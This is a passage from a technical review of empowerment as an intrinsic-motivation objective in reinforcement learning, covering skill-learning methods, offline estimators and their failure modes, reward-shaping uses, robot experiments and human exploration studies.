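Their second algorithm does without separate codes and treats the trajectory itself as the option. One network chooses actions as the agent goes along. Another, which also sees the final observation, learns to name the actions that led there. The reward is the sum over all steps of the difference between the two log-probabilities. The second network can learn from any experience, including random wandering, which makes it much easier to train. Gregor and colleagues report these averages after learning, converted here to bits:

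| World | Steps | Empowerment (bits) | Equivalent number of end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 cells | 25 | 8.7 | 403 |
| Three-dimensional scene, seen as images | 12 | 7.8 | 221 |
| Grid of 6 by 6 cells with three pushable blocks | 15 | 10.2 | about 1,200 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 6.6 | 99.5 |

The digits are the most informative case because the right answer is known. The agent could raise or lower either digit by one, and the world then showed a random handwritten example of each. There are 3.6 billion possible pictures, but the agent can choose between only 100 pairs of digits, and the estimate came very close to 100. Adding two randomly moving objects to the four rooms did not change the agent's empowerment. Both results fit the principle that variety outside the agent's control should not count towards its empowerment.

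### DIAYN and DADS

Later methods, called mutual-information skill learning, used the same idea to learn a repertoire of behaviour before any task is known. Two of the best known are DIAYN, from *Diversity Is All You Need* by Eysenbach and colleagues, and DADS, from *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* by Sharma and colleagues. They expand the mutual information in opposite directions.

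| | DIAYN | DADS |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | $I(Z;S)$ | $I(Z;S' \mid S)$ |
| Expansion | $H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$ | $H(S' \mid S) - H(S' \mid S, Z)$ |
| Learned network | $q(z \mid s)$, the skill given a state | $q(s' \mid s, z)$, the next state given a state and a skill |
| Reward | $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$ | $\log q(s' \mid s, z) - \log \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)$ |

DIAYN rewards a skill for visiting states that identify it, counting every state along the way instead of only the last, and adds a bonus for varied actions. DADS rewards a skill for next states that are likely under that skill and unlikely under $L$ other skills drawn at random. It learns a network that predicts what each skill will do, so a planner can later chain skills together. Follow-up work applied DADS to physical robots.

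DIAYN keeps the source fixed instead of learning it, and *IR-VIC* (2019) does the same in its version of Gregor and colleagues' method. A learned source more often picks the skills that already score well, so the others get less practice. Ji and colleagues prove that fixing a uniform source loses nothing in principle, because the policy can relabel its skills. If the best source would use one behaviour half the time, the policy can assign that behaviour to half of the codes. Their proof assumes a continuous range of codes, which a small set can only approximate.

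Methods of this kind raise effective empowerment. Their reward measures how distinguishable the skills are when the agent carries them out, usually from a fixed starting state, but does not compare that state with others. If the robot always begins in the blind corridor, it learns skills that lead from there to different parts of the maze. It gets no reward for going to the junction and waiting there, and if every skill ended at the junction, the mutual information would be zero.

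Once the skills are as distinguishable as they can be, the mutual information they achieve from a starting state equals that state's potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues therefore describe a learned set of skills as a probe of its starting state. To seek potential empowerment, an agent would need this value for every state, and a second policy that moves towards states with higher values. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier work that does this at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions. Mohamed and Rezende's agents did seek states of high estimated empowerment, but mostly in small grids.

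Mutual information also does not increase when skills differ by more than the decoder needs to tell them apart. Two skills that end a millimetre apart can score as well as two that end in different rooms. METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) therefore replaces mutual information with a measure that includes distance. It learns a map of states in which one time step covers at most one unit, and it rewards each skill for travelling in its own direction on that map. Skills then spread out over places that take many steps to reach.

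In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2025), Zheng and colleagues argued that the existing theory of mutual-information skill learning can largely explain METRA's advantages, which had seemed to count against mutual information as an objective. They also presented a simpler method within that theory that performs comparably. If they are right, performance depends heavily on how a method represents states and trains its estimator, and less on its stated objective.

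### Learning from recorded data alone

All these methods need the agent to try out its skills while it learns. Often the agent can't act and has only a large collection of recordings made by some other policy. A skill decoder can't learn from these recordings because they contain no skill codes. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, avoid this problem by using the fact that effective empowerment depends on a policy only through its state occupancy, the discounted share of future time that each skill spends in each state. An agent can learn this occupancy from other policies' recordings.

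Let $p^z(s^+ \mid s)$ be the occupancy of skill $z$ from state $s$, and let the $K$ skills be equally likely. The effective empowerment is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z=1}^{K} E_{s^+ \sim p^z(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\log_2 \frac{p^z(s^+ \mid s)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z'} p^{z'}(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

This is the average score from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, with skills in place of actions. Suppose an agent spends 80% of its future in the left-hand room under one skill and 80% in the right-hand room under another, with the rest in the hall between them. Time in either room identifies the skill and contributes one bit. Time in the hall contributes nothing, so the total is 0.8 bits.

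**Occupancy models.** The occupancy obeys a recursion:

$$p^z(s^+ \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}(s^+ = s) + \gamma\, E_{s'}\big[p^z(s^+ \mid s')\big]$$

The present state accounts for a share $1-\gamma$ of the discounted future, and what happens from the next state onward accounts for the rest. Garg and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, which puts the average future state about 100 steps ahead. To train on a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, one finds the action the current policy would take at $s'$ and adjusts the estimate at $s$ to fit. The recording can come from any agent, acting for any purpose. The candidate futures $s^+$ come at random from the whole dataset and almost never coincide with $s$, so the first term of the recursion would almost never appear in training without a second loss, which trains the model on the case $s^+ = s$.

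The models map each pair of state and skill, and each possible future state, to a point in a 256-dimensional space. The closer a future state's point is to the pair's point, the higher that state's occupancy. This makes each skill's occupancy a Gaussian in that space, which the estimator can easily sample from.

The method also has to learn the skills themselves. It takes a recorded state and a randomly chosen skill, varies only that skill's action at that moment, and moves the action in the direction it estimates would raise effective empowerment. A penalty keeps the action close to the recorded one, because the occupancy models are unreliable for untried actions.

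After a million training steps, the method samples from each of the 50 skills' clouds and computes the average score in the formula above. Garg and colleagues take this value as an estimate of potential empowerment because the policy has been trained to maximize it. The estimate could not exceed the true potential empowerment if the occupancies were exact. Because they are learned, the estimate is the mutual information under the model, and errors can make it too high or too low.

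### Maps and exploration results

Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. They could not compute the exact empowerment in these environments, so they checked whether the maps showed high values where one would expect them. For a four-legged robot in a maze, the estimate peaks at the two corridor junctions and falls off in dead ends and corners. For the same robot in an arena with a ball, it peaks around the ball. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, it drops sharply at the teleporter entrances.

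They also tracked the estimate over recorded movements. It rises as the robot walks up to the ball, drops when the robot kicks the ball away, and recovers as the robot catches up. For a robot arm, the estimate rises as the gripper closes on a block, falls while the arm carries the block through the air, and rises again when the arm puts it down. Garg and colleagues explain the fall by noting that the gripper has to stay closed to hold the block. That is plausible, but one could have explained a rise just as easily, so this example is weaker evidence than the junctions or the teleporters.

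For comparison they adapted four existing estimators to recorded data, one of them originally made for language-model agents. None produced a comparable map:

| Estimator | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DADS-Empowerment | Skills and future states | At its ceiling almost everywhere |
| CF-Empowerment | Recorded actions and future states | Coarse trends, with much noise |
| CF-FlowBC-Empowerment | Recorded actions and future states | No meaningful map |
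| DV-Empowerment | Recorded actions and future states | Virtually unbounded values |

The comparison is uneven. Three of the four other methods measure a different quantity: how much a single recorded action affects the future, given how the recording policy behaved. Even a perfect estimator would give a small value wherever that policy's actions varied little. The fourth had 15 skills, compared with 50 for the new method, so its highest possible value was lower.

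Garg and colleagues then froze the estimator and used it to guide exploration in tasks where an agent gets no reward until it reaches its goal. Adding empowerment directly to the reward could keep the agent in a highly empowered state when it should move on. They instead trained a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere on a trajectory, before or after the current step, and added this prediction to what the policy maximises. An agent that has passed through a junction therefore doesn't lose the bonus by leaving it. The bonus fades to zero halfway through training.

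They tested this on four tasks with two or three datasets each, nine combinations in all, and ran each method with five random seeds. The base agent was contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to recognise which actions lead to which future states. Adding the empowerment bonus improved performance in five combinations and made no clear difference in the other four. The improvements were on both datasets for moving a cube with the robot arm, two of three for the maze, and one of two for the teleporters. The bonus also helped on the cube, maze and teleporter tasks when they combined it with random network distillation, a method that rewards unfamiliar states. They report the results as learning curves, without a table of success rates.

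For each combination, Garg and colleagues tried three bonus weights and reported the best, whereas the base agent has no weight to choose. This favours the bonus somewhat, because the best of three noisy results tends to look good. On one maze dataset, all three weights beat the base agent, so selection cannot fully explain the gain there. On one cube dataset, the smallest weight hardly helped.

The ball produced some of the most convincing maps, but the two combinations with the ball were among those that showed no clear gain. So a map that looks right does not guarantee better exploration. In that task the agent starts about three units behind the ball and has to push it to one of eight places, and learning that the ball matters may be easier than pushing it to the right place.

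### Ceilings and trivial differences

An estimate based on $K$ equally likely skills can never exceed $\log_2 K$ bits. The ceiling is 3.91 bits for 15 skills, 4.91 for the 30 codes used by Gregor and colleagues, and 5.64 for 50 skills. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, points out that $K$ is hard to choose because the right number depends on features of the world that the designer doesn't know.

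Contrastive estimators have a similar ceiling. They learn to pick the true action or outcome from a set that also contains false ones, and with $N$ candidates their estimates cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ bits. One of Garg and colleagues' baselines used seven false candidates for each true one, which capped its estimates at 3 bits. In the maze of 10 by 10 cells, where five-step empowerment is above 3 bits everywhere, a perfect estimator with this limit would give every cell the same value of 3 bits. A flat map with all its values near the ceiling is the sign of this failure. Raising $K$ or $N$ tests whether the plateau is real, because the values on an artificial plateau will rise with the ceiling.

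A map can also reach the ceiling when the skills differ only trivially. In a deterministic world with a deterministic policy, each skill follows one exact path. If no two paths share a state after the first, Garg and colleagues show that the mutual information is $\gamma \log_2 K$, however close together the paths run. With their settings that is 5.59 bits, whether a robot's 50 skills explore a building or twitch a leg by slightly different amounts. A high estimate with end states that lie close together is a sign of this problem.

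Their remedy resembles the one for the pendulum. They add a little random noise to every action, which sets a resolution and makes nearby paths overlap. Yet when they varied the noise a thousandfold in one maze, the final estimate hardly changed. Perhaps the Gaussian clouds in the occupancy models already blur neighbouring states, in which case the resolution depends on the network as well as the noise the designer chose.

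The penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour can also distort the map. In one dataset, most recordings near the ball showed the robot dribbling. With a penalty ten times the usual one, every skill made the robot dribble there, and the empowerment estimate dropped at the ball, where it should have been highest. A low estimate from recorded data can therefore mean that the recordings lack variety, even if the agent would have plenty of control.

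### Chance, copying and the wrong comparison

Kwon found a problem in Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm when the world is random. There the option is the whole trajectory, including the states the agent passes through. The reward counts what the end state reveals about the actions but leaves out what it reveals about the chance events along the way. The missing term is

$$b = \sum_t \log_2 \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, s_f)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t)}$$

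where $\tau_t$ is the history up to step $t$. In a deterministic world both probabilities are 1 and the term vanishes. In a random one it accumulates over the trajectory.

In Kwon's deterministic test worlds, the original algorithm reached maximum empowerment. In the random versions, it fell short of the maximum and failed to reach distant states. Kwon added learned models of the transitions to supply the missing term, and the corrected agents reached all 35 rooms in a noisy grid. When one room held a large reward, the corrected agent learned to head for it, and to go to the nearest ordinary room if random events made the large reward unreachable, while the original algorithm just went to the closest room.

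The correction has a drawback that Kwon does not discuss. Suppose an agent has only one action, which sends it at random to one of eight rooms. The original reward is 0 bits, as it should be for an agent without a choice, but the missing term adds 3 bits. Because a trajectory always determines its own end state, the corrected quantity is the entropy of the end states, which counts luck as control. Kwon measured this same entropy in the experiments. The corrected agents do cover more ground, but their higher figures in random worlds are not evidence that they have more empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it. Skills with separate codes avoid the problem, because a code chosen in advance carries no information about later random events.

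Belikov describes the opposite error, in which an agent earns credit by copying. A dealer draws cards one at a time and stacks them on a table, and a robot waves its left hand for red and its right for black. The stack then reveals every action, so the robot earns one bit per card, the same false credit as for the umbrella and the rain. The reward falls to zero if the calculation uses the probability of each action given what the robot had just seen, instead of the overall probability of the action sequence. The result is no longer a mutual information, and it can be negative. If the dealer removes each card after showing it, a robot that keeps copying scores −1 bit for a single card.

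Contrastive estimators can also measure the wrong thing altogether. It is convenient to take the false outcomes from other recordings in the same batch, but most of those began in other states. Belikov shows that the estimator then measures

$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S' \mid S)$$

Only the second term concerns the agent's control. If recordings come equally from eight sealed rooms in which no action has any effect, the next observation can be predicted perfectly from the room alone, so the estimate can reach 3 bits where the true empowerment is 0. CF-Empowerment corrects for this by training a second network that takes only the state as input and subtracting its output. To detect the error, one can replace each recorded action with another that the agent might have taken in the same state. If the estimator scores the altered pairs as highly as the recorded ones, its value comes from the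 states, not the actions.

The estimator behind DV-Empowerment has no built-in ceiling, and its samples vary so much that its values can grow almost without limit. In a finite world, any value above the logarithm of the number of action sequences or of distinguishable outcomes must be wrong. Continuous worlds have no such counts, so the safest test is still to run the estimator first in a world small enough to calculate the answer, as Mohamed and Rezende did.

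## Using empowerment as a reward for agents and robots

An agent needs a rule for using its estimate of empowerment to choose actions. The greedy rule in the pendulum tests compared states one step ahead. A reinforcement learning agent can learn a policy that also takes later states into account, and researchers have used empowerment in reinforcement learning in four main ways.

| Use of empowerment | What the agent maximises | Sign that it is failing |
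|---|---|---|
| Whole reward | The empowerment of the states it visits | It finds one good state and stays there |
| Bonus | Task reward plus weighted empowerment | Its empowerment stays high but the task remains undone |
| Pre-training | Empowerment first, then task reward | It learns the task no faster than an untrained agent |
| Guide to exploration | Task reward, while empowerment influences which actions it tries | It keeps trying actions in the same small region |

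### Empowerment as the whole reward

Without a task, the agent can maximise the discounted sum of the empowerment of the states it visits:

$$J(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later states count for less. Unlike the greedy rule, this objective lets an agent pass through poor states on the way to better ones. The robot at the crossroads had 3.17 bits of empowerment there, 2.81 bits in the corridors and 3.70 bits in the hall. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, walking to the hall pays off for a corridor of up to about 90 steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the limit is about 8 steps. (These figures are an illustration and ignore the different values near the ends of the corridor.)

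Once the robot reaches the middle of the hall, it stops. This objective would give it no reason to open a door it had never tried, even if the door led to a larger hall.

An agent that maximises effective empowerment keeps moving, but it need not go far. Belikov explains this with an identity for the entropy of the states an agent visits:

$$H(S') = H(S' \mid S) + I(S;S')$$

The first term on the right is the variety of next states from the agent's current state. In a deterministic world, one-step effective empowerment measures only this term. An agent can therefore score well by moving around a small area where it always has several next states to choose from.

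The agent might also fixate on a single object, such as a switch with many settings. An agent with a notebook could earn reward for each random symbol it wrote, because the page shows exactly what it wrote. Belikov compares this to addictive computer games, which also offer many predictable responses.

Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve this problem and proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would lose some of its actions or control them less precisely. Its empowerment would then fall, so it would have to leave its switch or notebook to recharge. Other agents could also disturb a comfortable spot, though not if they behaved predictably or divided the territory among themselves. Their presence could even create new distractions, since an agent with 32 possible messages could earn 5 bits per exchange from a partner that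 repeated each message. Belikov presents the energy limit as a plan for an experiment and reports no results.

### Occupying future paths

The maximum occupancy principle is an alternative objective that rewards an agent for continuing to act in varied ways. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with empowerment in their small grid with two food sources. In the version they simulated, the value of a state is the discounted sum of the entropies of the agent's future action choices, and the best policy satisfies

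$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\big(\gamma\,E[V(s') \mid s, a]\big)$$

The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its term in the sum. (In the full model, $s$ also includes the agent's beliefs about the food.)

Without discounting, this recursion counts the action sequences available to the agent, whereas empowerment counts the places it can reach. On the open grid, 3,125 five-step sequences lead to only 61 destinations. If all five actions are always available, even against a wall, every cell has the same value and the agent moves at random. The robot would keep wandering but would have no reason to prefer a junction to a dead end.

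The possibility of death breaks this symmetry in the food grid, where the agent loses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 from food and can store at most 30. At zero energy it can only stay where it is, so its action entropy is zero from then on. The occupancy agent moved around freely when it had more than about 15 units and headed for food when it had less. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that the goal-directed behaviour of such agents depends on this built-in pressure to survive. The empowerment agent faced the same pressure in the bicycle task, where a fall was permanent.

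The occupancy agent visited both food sources in 94% of episodes, while the empowerment agent stayed near one of them. This difference came partly from the empowerment agent's five-step horizon. It may also have come partly from how the agents chose actions, since the occupancy agent sampled its actions from a probability distribution and the empowerment agent always took the highest-scoring action.

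A third agent in the same experiment used active inference, which favours actions that the agent expects to lead to preferred and informative observations. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied how randomly it chose its actions, which greatly changed its behaviour and survival time. With the most random choices, it visited both sources in 80–85% of episodes and survived for about 539 steps. With nearly deterministic choices, it spent 99.8% of its time at one source and survived for about 4,883 steps.

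When their lifespans were matched, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote give no such count for the empowerment agent, so the evidence that it explores less is mainly maps of where the agents spent their time. The occupancy agent's wandering also had a drawback, because the most cautious active inference agents lived much longer.

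### Adding empowerment to a task reward

If there is a task, the designer can add empowerment to its reward:

$$r_t = \alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(s_{t+1})$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the task reward and the empowerment bonus. The bonus is meant to help most at the start, when the agent rarely receives task reward and has little else to learn from.

The empowerment bonus can outweigh the task. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step for waiting in one of the worst cells of the 10-by-10 maze. Its empowerment is 3.46 bits there and 5.52 bits in the best cell. With $\alpha = 1$, it will do the task only if $\beta$ is below about 0.49. The limit is far lower if the task gives 1 point once and then ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the best cell forever is worth about $552\beta$, so even $\beta = 0.002$ can make the robot avoid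 finishing. Garg and colleagues reduced this risk by basing the bonus on the highest empowerment along the whole trajectory and fading it out during training.

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, built the two objectives into a single equation. A Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Theirs adds the variational term for empowerment:

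$$V(s) = \max_{\pi,\,q}\; E_{a \sim \pi}\left[\alpha R(s,a) + E_{s'}\left[\beta \ln\frac{q(a \mid s',s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \gamma V(s')\right]\right]$$

As before, $q$ is the decoder that infers the action from its result. The agent earns the bonus when its action was hard to predict in advance but can be inferred from the result.

The policy and the decoder depend on each other, so the algorithm has two loops. The inner loop works like the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. For a fixed policy, the best decoder follows from Bayes' rule. For a fixed decoder, the best policy is

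$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}R(s,a) + E_{s'}\left[\ln q(a \mid s',s) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}V(s')\right]\right)$$

The inner loop alternates between these two steps until their results stop changing, and the outer loop then updates the values. Leibfried and colleagues proved that the optimal values are unique and that the method converges to them. Each outer update multiplies the largest possible error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 69 updates are enough to halve it.

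For example, suppose a robot with one move left can press one of two buttons, and only the left one earns a task reward of 1. If the buttons light different lamps, the decoder can always identify which one the robot pressed. With both weights set to 1, the best policy then presses the left button 73% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 raises this to 99.3%. If both buttons light the same lamp, varying the choice earns no bonus, so the best policy always presses the left button.

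Replacing the decoder with a uniform distribution turns the bonus into a reward for random actions, as in the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm. An agent trained with that algorithm would still press the right button 27% of the time when both buttons light the same lamp. With no task reward, the objective is the same as the occupancy objective that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated, apart from a constant.

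Leibfried and colleagues used one-step empowerment and summed it over time, arguing that this also favours states from which an agent can reach many others. The sum fails in an example from Belikov, where a lamp lights only if two successive button presses differ. The first press has no visible effect, and if it was random and left no trace, the second press alone doesn't determine the lamp's state. So the one-step values sum to 0 bits, but the two-step empowerment is 1 bit. The problem disappears if the sensed state records the first press, as Leibfried and colleagues assume in their theory, but a robot's sensors may not record everything relevant.

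Two algorithms were tested in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten random seeds each. In "empowered actor-critic", one policy maximises task reward and effective empowerment together. In "actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment", a separate policy learns to maximise empowerment, and a second agent receives the resulting state values as a bonus. The second algorithm comes closer to rewarding potential empowerment.

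Both algorithms learned faster at first in three pendulum tasks. The combined policy also sped up early learning for a simulated four-legged robot, and the separate bonus helped soft actor-critic with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. In final performance, the combined policy beat two older algorithms on every task except the hopper, but neither method consistently beat soft actor-critic alone. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that task reward and empowerment may sometimes favour different states. The comparison slightly favours the combined policy because it learned a model of the simulator's dynamics, while the other algorithms did not use one.

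### Exploration when rewards are rare

A bonus reward should help most when an agent almost never reaches its goal by chance. Researchers disagree about whether empowerment is a suitable bonus in such cases, because it measures control rather than learning. One argument in its favour is that an agent must learn how its world works before it can control that world. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes empowerment as a viable exploration strategy in practice, but describes its theoretical relationship to rewards for improving a world model as unclear.

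Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in simple grid worlds in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*. Each agent saw only a seven-by-seven square of cells, mostly in front of it, and received a single reward on reaching the goal. Two networks predicted the agent's next observation, one from the current observation alone and the other from that observation and the agent's action. The agent also received a bonus equal to the first network's error minus the second's, so the bonus was larger when knowing the action made the prediction more accurate.

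They compared this agent with a baseline that had no bonus and with a "curious" agent. The curious agent earned more for observations that a network found hard to compress and reconstruct, which are usually unfamiliar ones. Each agent had ten training runs per world, and a run that never succeeded counted as ten million steps. These are the average numbers of steps before the agents solved each task:

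| World | No bonus | Curiosity bonus | Empowerment-inspired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms joined by closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Locked door, with the key in the first room | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Corridor, with the key behind one door and the goal behind another | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

In the three rooms, both bonuses helped greatly, and curiosity helped more. With the locked door, the agents did not differ significantly. After Massari and colleagues removed one unusual run, the curious agent was faster than the other two, but the empowerment-inspired agent was still no faster than the baseline. In the corridor, the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest.

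The corridor result is weaker evidence of a difference from the baseline than its p-value of 0.041 suggests, because Massari and colleagues chose the direction of each one-sided test after looking at the learning curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so only one of the three worlds shows a clear benefit over no bonus.

The bonus may also have measured novelty, in addition to control. Both networks were still learning, so the difference between their errors depended partly on how much each had trained on the current situation. Some of the benefit in the three rooms could therefore have come from novelty.

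### Using empowerment to choose which actions to try

Adding a bonus to the reward has other drawbacks, which Kobayashi (2026) tries to avoid in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*. When a designer changes the weight of the bonus, the agent has to relearn the value of its states before its behaviour changes. The bonus also keeps shifting as the agent learns, which makes those values hard to estimate. Even after training, the agent's policy may differ from the best one for the task.

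Kobayashi therefore leaves the task reward unchanged and uses empowerment only when the agent selects an action. In best-of-N sampling, the agent samples $N$ actions from its policy and takes the one with the highest empowerment score. With $N = 1$, the agent follows the original policy, and a larger $N$ gives empowerment more influence. The agent can only take actions that its policy could have produced. The method works with algorithms that can learn from actions selected by a different policy, such as soft actor-critic.

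Changing $N$ also changes the time each decision takes, which can make a robot's controller unstable. One alternative is to keep $N$ fixed and choose among the candidates at random, giving candidate $i$ with score $J_i$ the probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta J_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta J_j}}$$

A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more likely to pick the best-scoring candidates. However, the same $\beta$ can have different effects in different states, because empowerment scores can be much larger in some states than in others. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, the agent picks the best one 67% of the time. If the scores in another state are 10, 20 and 30, it picks the best one almost every time, even though the scores are in the same proportions.

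Kobayashi divides the scores by their average, which in this example would make the probability about 51% in both states. A second parameter then changes the shape of the formula to control how strongly the agent favours high scores. The designer can adjust this parameter at any time without retraining the agent or slowing its decisions.

Kobayashi reports that the method gave flexible control over exploration in toy problems and improved learning in complex simulated locomotion tasks. The scores come from learned models, as in the experiment by Massari and colleagues. Kobayashi notes that errors in these models may attract the agent to states where its actions increase uncertainty. Better exploration therefore doesn't prove that the agent was seeking control.

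### Pre-training before the task is known

An agent can also train on empowerment alone, then start learning a task from the resulting policy. The empowerment reward is removed before the task begins, so it can't permanently conflict with the task reward. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested this in a grid world with five actions.

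To avoid having to pick a single horizon, they combined several in what they call discounted empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is the empowerment over $k+1$ steps, and $H$ is the length of an episode. $\lambda$ was set to 0.95, which gives the ten-step value 63% of the one-step value's weight and the hundred-step value less than 1%. Terms that are equal in every cell raise all the totals by the same amount, so they don't hide the differences at shorter horizons.

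Schneider and colleagues calculated these values for every cell and used them as the reward for pre-training. They then trained the agents to reach particular goals. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, they repeated this second stage for every possible goal cell, 835 runs in all. Pre-trained agents needed less experience than agents that started from scratch. Among single horizons, an intermediate one worked best. Discounted empowerment did well without the need to tune the horizon, and the exact value of $\lambda$ made little difference.

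Starting from either of two policies beat starting from scratch. One was the source distribution from the capacity calculation, and the other sought out cells with high empowerment. The second did better, which is somewhat surprising because it tends to settle in one place, but well-connected cells in a grid also tend to be close to many of the possible goals.

Pre-training helped REINFORCE most and an actor-critic method less. It made no clear difference for PPO, a more advanced algorithm that learned from images of the grid. Schneider and colleagues report that DQN, which also used images, learned faster and performed better in the end with pre-training, though they describe the differences for both image-based algorithms as comparatively minor. They suspect that pre-training makes learning less erratic, which would help least when an algorithm already has other ways to do this, but they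 did not test this explanation separately.

Schneider and colleagues needed to know what every action did in every cell to calculate exact empowerment, whereas the agents that started from scratch had to discover this for themselves. The count of training experience leaves out this advantage of pre-training. The baseline was also an untrained policy, so the experiments do not show whether empowerment prepares an agent better than curiosity or state entropy would.

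### From simulation to a physical robot

All the results in this section so far come from grid worlds or simulated bodies. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) pointed out that Mohamed and Rezende's tests did too.

The main problem for a physical robot is collecting enough experience to train the networks. Simulated agents can fall over millions of times without damage, but a real robot wears out and needs people to maintain it.

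*Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training D'Kitty, a physical four-legged robot, with off-DADS, a version of the DADS skill-learning method that can reuse experience from earlier policies. The robot trained for 20 hours over three days, including maintenance, and collected about 300,000 samples. It learned to stay upright within the first hour and spent the next few hours trying to move without falling. By the end, it had learned to walk in different directions with two distinct gaits.

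This experiment shows that a reward for distinguishable skills can produce walking on real hardware without a reward for walking. But some of the behaviour had other causes. Staying upright made each episode longer, which gave the robot an incentive to balance before it had learned any distinct skills. The harness and cables also restricted its movements. Like other skill-learning experiments, this one concerns only effective empowerment.

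Collecting enough data on a real robot is still slow. The D'Kitty robot collected about 15,000 samples per hour. At that rate, the 2.7 million steps that the empowerment-inspired agent needed for the locked door would take 180 hours, for a task with one key and two small rooms. The comparison is rough, since a step in a grid differs from a sample from a robot, but slow data collection explains why so much of this research stays in simulation.

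### People playing a discovery game

People also explore without an explicit reward, and their choices can show whether they prefer outcomes that give them more options. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects, which they can combine further.

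Random trial and error soon becomes inefficient in such a game. If players can combine an element with itself, the first four elements allow only 10 pairs, but 720 objects would allow 259,560. Players therefore benefit from making objects that lead to many others. Brändle and colleagues found that players tended to prefer such objects and concluded that empowerment contributes to how people explore.

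The sample is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't explain why players made these choices. An object that leads to many others is also more likely to produce something on the next attempt, so a player who wanted only immediate success would often choose the same object as one who wanted more options later. Researchers can distinguish the two motives only when they favour different choices, such as when a combination is likely to succeed but creates an object that leads to no others.

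Experiments in which people intervene on a system can separate motives such as empowerment and curiosity more directly. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that both children and adults are sensitive to controllability and variability when they intervene to learn about causes. This fits the idea that people use control to learn. If they do, empowerment and curiosity would often lead them to the same actions.

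## Whether empowered agents are better prepared for later tasks

The usual argument for empowerment is that keeping its options open should prepare an agent to do better when a task arrives. Salge and colleagues begin their review by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared life with and without one. Salge and colleagues left open when maximising empowerment would help with a task specified later. Schneider and colleagues' pre-training results support the preparedness argument in a grid world, but they don't show why it should hold or where it would fail.

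### Empowerment and centrality

Suppose the robot's errand is equally likely to take it to any other state of its world. Its expected travel time is then the average distance from the place where it waits. Graph theorists measure this with closeness centrality, the inverse of the total distance from a node $v$ to all the others:

$$C(v) = \left(\sum_{u \neq v} d(v,u)\right)^{-1}$$

Here $d(v,u)$ is the smallest number of actions needed to get from $v$ to $u$. Klyubin and colleagues had compared empowerment with average distance in one maze of 100 cells. *On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) made the same comparison in two much larger graphs.

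One graph described an agent that could see and push a box on an open grid. Following every possible sequence of 30 moves, starting with the agent standing on the box, produced 419,121 states of agent and box. Among the states in which the box had not moved, closeness and empowerment over three, five and seven steps were both higher near the box. When the agent could not reach the box within the horizon, empowerment was constant, but closeness still varied from state to state.

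The way Anthony and colleagues built this graph may explain part of the correlation. The graph contains every state within 30 moves of the box, so states near the box would be close to the middle even if the box did nothing. On an open grid with no box and the same 30-move limit, states in the middle would still have the highest closeness, although empowerment would be the same everywhere. They found similar results with graphs of 20, 25 and 30 moves, but all three graphs were centred on the box.

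The other graph, a random network of 400,000 nodes, avoids this problem. A few of its nodes have very many links and most have few, as in the World Wide Web. Empowerment again correlated with closeness, but the correlation weakened when the horizon was so long that almost all nodes had the same empowerment, as in the maze at 100 steps.

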